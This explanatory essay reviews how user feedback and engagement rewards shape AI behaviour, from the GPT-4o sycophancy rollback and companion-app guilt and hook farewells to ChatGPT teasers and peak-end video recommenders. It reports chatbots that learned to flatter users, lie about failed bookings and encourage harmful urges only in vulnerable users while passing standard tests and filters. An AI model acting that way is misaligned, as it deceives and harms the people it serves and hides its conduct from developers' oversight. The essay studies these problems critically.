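The best-known case is the GPT‑4o update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, users complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and often inappropriately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that recent updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

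The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The new thumbs reward was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the main reward signal had weakened, as described earlier, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Its post doesn't include the reward weights or any results for the thumbs reward alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much user feedback contributed.

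Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, and that it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good.

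The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a candidate model labelled "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned against releasing it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's own post says that hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, user approval outweighed the testers' doubts, but the accounts differ on how specific those doubts were.

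In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The value of that promise depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counts users who return as satisfied, the HH model also did well by that standard. The Chai team used retention to check its conversation-length metric, but that check wouldn't catch a flattering model that people enjoy using. OpenAI could instead ask users to rate advice again after they have acted on it, when some may reverse their ratings, or use simulated hindsight, which shows raters plausible consequences before they rate.

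Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) expected targeted fixes to bring only small improvements and a full solution to require more substantial changes to training. OpenAI has since retired GPT‑4o and says that GPT‑5, a later default model, cut sycophancy by more than two thirds. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, also describes improvements in outside tests. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT‑5.2 substantially safer than GPT‑4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT‑5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. The article doesn't explain how OpenAI now weights user feedback. OpenAI could have reduced sycophancy with a penalty or a better test without changing its thumbs reward, so these improvements don't show whether it has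 kept its promise.

### What human raters prefer

Researchers had linked human ratings to sycophancy well before the GPT‑4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date. When a user asked whether the assistant was sure of its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

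To find out whether human judgments encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset called HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply of each pair. GPT‑4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted this model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters care about that feature, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, or a weight of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped a reply win.

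Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to grade replies from three preference datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For each dataset, they calculated the gap between how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 10.6 points (35.5 percent of pairs versus 24.9 percent), and the remaining pairs were ties.

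| Dataset | Who chose between the replies | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries, in a project on diverse values | 1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the 2023 regression controlled for truthfulness and still found that a reply was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest match to the thumbs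 feedback that companies train on, since its voters judge replies to their own messages. It also has by far the largest gap where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. That figure may come from few examples, because the researchers required only 100 comparisons to report a category.

### Whether training makes it worse

Even a small preference in the data can have a large effect once an algorithm optimises for it, but experiments on this have given mixed results. Sharma and colleagues measured several kinds of sycophancy while Anthropic's Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an older model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes and agreed with wrong answers less often.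 Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The comparison favoured the agreeable replies, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Still, the result suggests that a reward model trained partly on human judgments can favour a wrong answer over a correct one that lacks an explanation.

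The main counter-evidence comes from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which tested how models commented on poems when the user expressed no opinion, liked the poem or disliked it. It measured the positivity gap, which is how often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it did so when the user disliked it. A model that ignores the user's opinion would have a gap near zero. Starling-LM, an open model trained by reinforcement learning, had a gap of 63 points (70 percent minus 7). But OpenChat-3.5, the model Starling was trained from, had only a slightly smaller gap, so the training had barely increased it. When Starling's reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies from OpenChat-3.5, the gap shrank as the number of replies grew.

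Papadatos and Freedman found the opposite with a second reward model, UltraRM, where the gap widened as the number of replies increased. They offer two explanations for Starling's result. Its reward model learned only from AI-generated preferences, which may lack the direct bias of human raters, or it may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. UltraRM is nearly twice the size and learned partly from human preferences, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Developers therefore can't assume that every reward model rewards flattery, and they need to test their own.

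Removing human raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score replies against written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. A model also wrote the criteria, and some rewarded agreement without mentioning it. Those for supportiveness, for example, favoured replies to users that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with these criteria, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test messages, compared with 36.9 percent for criteria that favoured the opposite values and 37.9 percent for a neutral judge. The researchers had searched for the 20 values most likely to increase inappropriate agreement. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

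### Singling out users who reward bad advice

None of these experiments trained a model on feedback from the person it was talking to. The 2024 simulation by Williams and colleagues, the one with the failed bookings, did, and the results were much worse. A language model played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, kept the ones with especially good or bad feedback, and trained on those single labels. There were four settings:

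| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use, violence or theft | To encourage the urge and give advice on acting on it |
| Booking | Not hearing about an error | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Good experiences after making the harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
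| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which the researchers call unrealistic for therapy. They then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model read a short description of each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it needed only a cue that distinguished the groups.

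A hypothetical example shows how a chatbot can gain approval by targeting users. Of 1,000 users, 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. One that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets all 1,000. Targeting raises the approval rate only from 98 to 100 percent, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

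Standard tests also failed to detect the harm. Even when every user in training was gameable, the models often scored no worse afterward on two sycophancy tests from the 2023 work or on a widely used toxicity test. When 2 percent of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. In the therapy setting, mixing safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful replies, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total.

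The researchers also tried having another model, GPT‑4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot trained with filtering stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. In other settings, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. Inspecting highly rated replies from the training conversations would serve a developer better than a general test, which may never include the cue that triggers the behaviour.

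An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and they describe their setting about risky choices as unrealistic. They reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. That seems plausible for therapy, and even more so for bookings, where any user who can't see the error might approve of the lie. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so the simulation offers no evidence about whether models learn to build towards a strong close.

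Later evidence suggests that commercial models already respond to the kind of cue they would need to target particular users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test messages, each written for a fictional person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT‑4o mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages whose senders seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of those whose senders seemed open to it, so the people who most need an objection appear to be the least likely to get one. The experiment doesn't show whether training on user feedback caused this, and because the profiles were short, accurate and invented, it doesn't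 show how often the problem occurs in real use.

### What people reward after a whole conversation

Experiments suggest that people would give the ratings that train models to be sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases where a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

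One of these experiments comes close to a real conversation rating. Eight hundred people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, then rated it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the *Science* article, report that participants rated the sycophantic version 9 percent higher for quality, or 0.46 points on a 7-point scale. Participants also said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again, but they were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They were about equally likely to call either version objective or fair, so asking users whether a chatbot was biased wouldn't reveal the sycophancy.

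The 9 percent difference is between two extremes. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, and they had no neutral version. Some of the gap may come from people's dislike of a chatbot that always blames them, and the gap would probably be smaller with a balanced chatbot.

Another of the experiments varied both the tone and content of a single reply to an imagined conflict. A friendlier tone didn't change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. It increased their trust in the AI's morals, but only when the reply disagreed with them. This resembles the airline chats, where a pleasant tone mattered more when the company had not solved the problem. A warm closing message may therefore protect a chatbot's rating most when the chatbot has told the user something unwelcome,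 which is harmless if the unwelcome part is true and the chatbot doesn't leave it out.

In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot was told to side with the user in every round, so it's impossible to tell which rounds raised its ratings. An experimenter could find out by having it side with the user only in the first four rounds or only in the last four. The preprint's confidence interval implies that the quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so detecting a difference half as large as the original 0.46 would take roughly 600 people in each group. Even then, a chatbot that started siding with the user halfway through could get a higher rating because the user enjoyed winning the argument.

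## Farewells, teasers and follow-up offers in deployed chatbots

Some widely used chatbots try to keep people talking when a conversation could end. Companion apps often respond to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay. In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that it ended complete answers by hinting that it had left something out. Keeping someone talking is a different goal from earning a good rating, and some of these tactics prolong conversations but lower ratings.

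### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would signal that the chatbot's next reply could be the last. They searched transcripts for 60 farewell expressions and found at least one in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. The share passed half in the longest conversations, although a longer transcript also has more room for one of the expressions to appear.

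They then audited six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. OpenAI's GPT‑4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the bot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers coded the bot's answers for emotional manipulation and found it in 59.0 percent of answers on PolyBuzz, 57.0 percent on Talkie, 31.0 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai, 13.5 percent on Chai and none on Flourish. In Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than the team had expected.

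The paper's headline figure of 37 percent leaves out Flourish; across all six apps, it is 31 percent. A language model wrote the users' side of the conversations and the researchers supplied the 1,200 farewells, though the abstract describes the farewells as real. The audit measured the bots' answers, which were real.

De Freitas and colleagues connect the results to how the companies earn money. Flourish, the only one of the six apps without paid extras, operates as a public benefit corporation. That is suggestive, but it is one app, and the study did not examine whether its developer had trained it to let people go or had only instructed it to. Chai doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because its team had published a method for training on whether users continue a conversation, yet its rate was the lowest of the five commercial apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers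 picked popular characters at random, and some may have been written to be possessive. Leaving after four exchanges also invites a remark about leaving early.

### What the tactics do to people

In the first experiment, 1,161 Americans each chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT‑4 companion called Jessie. The website then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app that ended with one of the same five messages or a plain "Okay. That's all for now", and reported how likely they would be to stop using the app.

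| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the audit | Messages sent afterward | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hook: there is "one more thing" to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
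| Guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, appeared in 3.2 percent of manipulative answers, and the researchers did not test it. The tactics' shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some answers must have been counted under more than one tactic.

All five tested messages kept people longer than the ordinary, kind goodbye did. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×" refers to the increase over that goodbye in the number of messages people sent after the hook. People who got the hook sent nearly 16 times as many messages, but that was three or four messages instead of almost none. They stayed for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for people who got the ordinary goodbye.

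Hooks were the most effective tactic but far from the most common. If the companies had optimised their bots' farewells for messages sent afterward, hooks should have dominated the audit. The apps instead relied mostly on complaints about leaving early and on guilt, the two weakest tactics. They may have picked up this style from the stories and role-play their models learned from, or from the way people write the characters. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, instructions or some side effect of training.

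To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them to rate their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment right after the farewell message. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect came through each feeling. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every manipulative message, but it did not make them stay longer, which fits people sending a short rebuke and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the effects.

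A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hook after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, and it worked equally well in both cases. After the longer conversation, people who got the hook scored 67.7 for curiosity on a 100-point scale, against 52.5 for those who got an ordinary goodbye, while their enjoyment scores were almost the same (56.8 and 57.7). But curiosity accounted for an estimated increase of only 6 or 7 seconds and about a quarter of a message, whereas the hook had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages in the first experiment. Participants also gave these scores after the conversation ended, so some may have reported curiosity because they remembered staying.

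Manners probably explain much of the rest, since the polite response to someone who says they have one more thing to say is to ask what it is. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 42.8 percent of participants responded politely and 75.4 percent said again that they were leaving. A company that counts messages would record those attempts to leave as engagement.

The comparison may also exaggerate the role of manipulation. All five manipulative messages invite a response, while "Goodbye and take care" does not. A harmless question, such as whether the user would like to pick up the same topic tomorrow, might also have produced an extra message or two. The website had told participants to say goodbye, so they may have been more willing to stay than people who had decided to leave on their own.

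### Opinions of the app

Guilt and restraint made people much more eager to stop using the imaginary app, more inclined to speak badly of it and more likely to think its maker deserved to be sued. The hook did not detectably increase any of these.

In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas explains this by saying that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when it takes the form of a hook. His own data suggest a slightly different explanation, because participants rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than the plain goodbye but didn't hold it against the app. They were also judging a hint they had only read about. Someone who waits for the "one more thing" and gets something trivial may be less forgiving, especially the tenth time.

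*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), the abstract of an April talk, reports that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to continue a conversation out of curiosity, a result not in the 2025 paper. If that holds up, hooks should lose some of their power as users learn to recognise them. The two versions otherwise differ little. The 2025 abstract mentions four preregistered experiments with 3,300 nationally representative adults, but the paper itself describes three with 3,458 participants and calls only the last two samples nationally representative.

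### ChatGPT's teasers

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that the update reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Within days, users were complaining about how answers ended. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion of 7 March in which one user had asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut. The answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make with it, without saying what it was.

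The 16 March entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) says that an update to GPT‑5.3 Instant "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", and gives as examples "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The 5 May entry says that the next default model, GPT‑5.5 Instant, "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that this change applied to casual requests for advice.

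The release notes give no cause for the teasers, and OpenAI has not published the training data or rewards that might have produced them. The teasers could plausibly have resulted from an attempt to remove dead ends that went too far, or from a reward based on user feedback that had too strong an effect. Both explanations fit the dates, but so does a change to the system prompt, which would not have required any training.

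The best outside evidence suggests that teasers come from the system prompt. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher about to join the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports 450 runs of OpenAI's GPT‑5 models on "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often drawn teasers. Without a system prompt, none of the answers contained a teaser. Nor did any of 864 answers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models to other questions, after the researcher overruled an AI judge on three of them. The raking question still drew teasers on the ChatGPT website on 16 March but not on 17 March, and several models seemed to have started and stopped producing them at the same time.

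These tests make it unlikely that training alone caused the teasers. But the researcher did not run the models with ChatGPT's system prompt, so the tests could not confirm that the prompt caused them. According to the post, training might still have made the models easy to prompt into using teasers.

Plain offers of further help, by contrast, appeared without any system prompt, so they are probably a result of training. They ended 19 percent of GPT‑5.3's answers in the second test, 57 and 71 percent of the answers from two smaller GPT‑5.4 models, 16 to 18 percent from three Claude models and 6 to 7 percent from two Gemini models. Teasers and offers are hard to separate, though. OpenAI counts "If you want…" as teaser-style phrasing, while the post would probably count many such sentences as offers.

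Users have had trouble turning off follow-up offers. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions" failed, but a blunter order never to end a response with a question worked. Later, in *Serious Report*, one user complained on OpenAI's forum that GPT‑5.6 kept suggesting next steps against their instructions, and asked for a setting to turn the suggestions off. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing something similar in Codex, its coding product, where a suggested next message appears in the user's text box and the user can disable the feature.

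### Two incentives at the goodbye

A system rewarded for engagement gains whenever the user sends another message. The Chai rule described earlier labels the last reply in a conversation as not engaging, so a courteous goodbye gets that label whenever the user then leaves. A system rewarded for ratings gains from a pleasant close and loses if its last message annoys the user.

The formula from the worked example, R = 0.4M + 0.3P + 0.3E, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a conversation has nine turns worth 6 each when the user says goodbye. A warm farewell is worth 8. A hook is worth 6 and leads to four more exchanges worth 5 each, because the "one more thing" disappoints. A guilt appeal is worth 3 and leads to one more exchange worth 3. These values are invented, but the message counts come from the first experiment.

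| Answer to the goodbye | Rating | Messages afterward | Rating plus one point per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm farewell | 7.3 | 0.23 | 7.5 |
| Hook | 5.6 | 3.60 | 9.2 |
| Guilt appeal | 4.0 | 0.93 | 4.9 |

Ratings alone favour the warm farewell. If the reward also counts extra messages and values each at more than about half a rating point, it favours the hook. Neither reward favours the guilt appeal, so a developer who saw guilt appeals disappear after adding ratings to an engagement reward could wrongly conclude that the ratings had dealt with manipulation. De Freitas makes a related point in the interview with Karpas, calling tactics that people don't recognise as manipulative particularly pernicious. Customers may leave an app over the tactics they notice, which gives the company a reason to drop those and keep the rest.

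Guilt, restraint and pressure to answer are consistent with a reward for engagement. A reward for high ratings is unlikely to produce them, because they make people want to leave the app. Compliments and good wishes are consistent with a reward for ratings, and the flattery in the withdrawn GPT‑4o update showed that they can also bring users back. Teasers are consistent with a reward for engagement and lose little goodwill. Offers of further help can satisfy both rewards, since a user may like being offered the next step and may also accept it.

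No one in these studies rated a conversation after getting a manipulative farewell, so the evidence linking these tactics to ratings comes from what people said about an imaginary app. Adding a rating box to the Jessie experiment could test the link directly. The rating incentive can also do harm at a goodbye, because it favours leaving out bad news such as a late correction or warning.

### Telling an offer from a hook

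TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes a chat in which ChatGPT explained heart valve replacement to the writer's satisfaction, then offered to cover what the operation feels like, how risky it is and what the survival rates are. The writer called this clickbait, but someone about to have the operation might welcome the same offers. Each one also states what information the user would get, so they can decline without wondering what they missed.

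The haircut teaser gives her no such choice, because she can learn the mistake only by asking, though the answer could have stated it in a sentence. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the effect of such lines to an information gap, the discomfort of knowing that something is missing. "Before you go" is harmless when the information follows in the same message, such as a reminder that the pharmacy closes at six, but it becomes a hook when the bot withholds the information until the user replies. A question the chatbot needs answered before it can help is neither an offer nor a hook.

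A developer can test for this distinction by having annotators read a sample of answers that end with an invitation, along with what the chatbot supplied when the user accepted. The annotators would mark whether the invitation named its content, and whether that content was short and important enough to belong in the original answer. How often users accept invitations would be a poor substitute, because the hook drew by far the most replies in the Jessie experiment.

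## Recommenders trained on the peaks and endings of sessions

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT's teasers came from training, but researchers deliberately gave extra weight to peaks and endings on Facebook Reels, Meta's feed of short videos. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization?*, a Stanford working paper, describes how they used the peak-end rule to decide which videos to credit when a user came back.

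### Giving a few videos the credit for a return

Suppose a woman watches forty short videos on Monday evening and opens the app again on Tuesday. The log doesn't show which video brought her back, or whether any did. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Kuaishou, describes retention as feedback on many interactions that is hard to divide among single items. Kuaishou's system uses reinforcement learning to shorten the total time between a user's sessions, without dividing that feedback among videos. Pinterest has better evidence of what brings people back, because they save images there to look at again. Its system in *Save, Revisit, Retain* links each save to later revisits, which may come days or weeks afterward. People often watch short videos passively, without leaving a similar record.

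The Reels system works in three stages, called attribution, prediction and optimization. The attribution stage uses the peak-end rule to pick out a session's peak and its ending as the most memorable moments. Suppose a woman watches forty videos in a session. The eighth is a recipe that she watches twice and sends to her sister, and the last is a clip of a dog. The system attributes her later return, or her failure to return, to the recipe and the dog clip, and ignores the other thirty-eight videos. The Alexa team's rule, which gave every reply the conversation's final score, would have given all forty videos the same label.

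In the prediction stage, a model learns from these selected moments to estimate whether people will return. In the optimization stage, its estimate joins the other predictions that the feed uses to rank videos. In its simplest form, a ranking function of this kind is

score = Σₖ wₖpₖ + w_r·p_r

Here pₖ is the predicted chance of a behaviour such as finishing or liking the video, p_r is the retention estimate, and the company sets the weights. So a video that is neither a peak nor an ending can still rank well if people are likely to watch it.

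The researchers tried several heuristics for the attribution stage, and the peak-end rule performed best. A developer adapting the idea for a chatbot would also need to compare a peak-only rule with an ending-only rule, because the peak alone could account for the combined rule's better performance.

A large, long-running field experiment then tested the system on Reels. The system significantly increased the number of daily Reels users and the total number of sessions. Use of the rest of the Facebook app also rose, so Reels was not simply taking visits from it. The researchers call this one of the largest gains observed on the platform and value it at about $555 million a year, though that figure is rougher than the rise in visits because it is estimated from public revenue statistics.

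The method depends on finding the peak, which at this scale a company must usually infer from behaviour. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, point out that someone may watch a video for a long time out of enjoyment or only out of passivity. Their model for YouTube Shorts separates how much people watch, how actively they respond and whether the response is positive or negative. It leaves how actively they respond out of the ranking score, because people can respond strongly to videos they dislike. A peak-end system that ignored whether a response was positive or negative could treat an infuriating video as the best moment of a session.

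*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason a long view may not mean that someone was interested. In its surveys, people often reported carrying on with something after realising that they didn't want it, which the paper calls tolerance. When a video platform stopped treating such views as ordinary signs of interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67 percent.

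### What the extra visits show

If the experiment assigned users to the two rankings at random, as such tests normally do, the new ranking caused the extra visits. A correlation between memorable videos and returning would be weaker evidence, because keen users watch for longer, so they have higher peaks, and they would probably come back soon anyway. For example, if one video in ten is a standout, a session of five videos has a 41 percent chance of including one, and a session of thirty has a 96 percent chance. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people came back sooner after longer sessions at all nine cut-offs it tested, from 2 to 38 minutes, though it calls the evidence observational. At the 5-minute cut-off, the medians differed by about 2.2 hours.

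The last video can mislead in a similar way, because how the user watched it partly reflects why she stopped. Someone who skips three videos and closes the app is probably bored, while someone who leaves halfway through a video she likes may have reached her bus stop and will probably be back. The ending therefore helps to predict whether a user returns, even if she never thinks of that video again. But a system that had learned only such correlations would probably not increase visits by changing the ranking, and the Reels system did increase them.

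People may return more often even if the sessions were no better. A feed with one remarkable video and thirty-nine dull ones might bring back more people than a feed of forty fairly good ones. Zou and colleagues add, citing earlier research, that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. If Meta's goal is return visits, the extra weight on the ending is justified and isn't ending bias, but some of it probably is if the goal is a pleasant half hour.

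Asking users of both the old and the new ranking two questions would help show whether the new ranking improves sessions or only makes people remember them more fondly. The first question would ask how much they enjoyed a video as soon as they finished or skipped it, with every video having the same small chance of triggering the question. The second would ask other users, the next day, how good the whole session had been. The average answer to the first estimates momentary value, and the average answer to the second estimates remembered value. Suppose both averages are 3.4 out of 5 under the old ranking. If the new ranking raises both to 3.6, the sessions have improved. If it lowers the first to 3.3 and raises the second to 3.8, people remember the sessions more fondly although they enjoyed the videos slightly less.

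Another experiment could test whether the order of the videos itself matters. The company would choose the same first twenty videos for two groups and randomize whether the strongest comes early or late. It would have to compare everyone assigned to each order, however far they got, because the order also affects when people stop.

Platforms can also judge a ranking by what users say about it. The Social Science Research Council has published an account by researchers working with Meta staff to change volunteers' Facebook feeds in response to the volunteers' feedback.

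### Recommenders trained on survey answers

Other recommenders learn from survey answers. On a large social platform, Meta researchers tested a question asking whether people intend to come back for similar content (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Retentive Relevance*, 2026). A second Meta survey, on Reels, asks about interests (Meta, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). The Kuaishou questionnaire mentioned earlier asks about satisfaction. Each survey asks about a single video, not the whole session.

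| Survey | What it asks | When it appears | Effect of ranking on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhshi and colleagues | How likely the user is to return for more posts like this one | Right after a video, even a skipped one | Sessions per user up 0.03 percent in 14 days |
| Meta, on Reels | How well the video matches the user's interests | After a video, in randomly chosen sessions | Total engagement up 5.2 percent; retention up, with no figure given |
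| Li and colleagues, at Kuaishou | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | During a video, after 7 seconds or half of it | Time in the app up 0.3 to 0.4 percent in 7 days |

Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether they helped predict who would watch videos on the platform the next day. Their baseline model used details of the video and each person's activity on the day they answered and over the past 28 days, and its predictions were right 78 percent of the time. Adding the person's answer raised that to 83 percent. Asking whether the video had been worth the person's time or matched their interests did not significantly improve the predictions.

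That is a large gain from one question about one video, but some of it may come from information about the user rather than the video. Someone who opens the app every evening can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. The answer also helped most with users who had little history on the platform, as one would expect if it made up for missing information about their habits. For them, AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random returner above a random non-returner) rose from 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for all users. A ranking system needs to know which video to show, so a better test would ask the same user about several videos and check whether the differences between the answers predict anything.

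In the live test, a second model estimated how each user would answer for each video. The feed promoted a video if the estimated probability of a positive answer was above 0.76 and demoted it if the probability was below 0.38. Users marked fewer videos as "not interested", so the estimates evidently contained some information about the videos themselves. But the effect on visits was tiny. Sessions per user rose by 0.030, with a margin of error of 0.026. The paper labels this figure both a percentage change and a change in percentage points, but only the first makes sense for a count. The published version claims only that intentions to return are linked to returning in the near term, which fits the evidence better than the 2025 preprint's claim that they underpin "long-term effectiveness".

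The interest survey shows the opposite pattern. A nearly identical question did not significantly improve predictions of who would return the next day in the study by Bakhshi and colleagues, yet Meta says that ranking Reels on its survey improved retention in tests, including one with more than 10 million users. Both results can be right, because predicting who will return is a different task from choosing videos that make people return. A developer therefore can't pick a training signal by checking how well it predicts retention, and has to test what happens when the system optimises for it.

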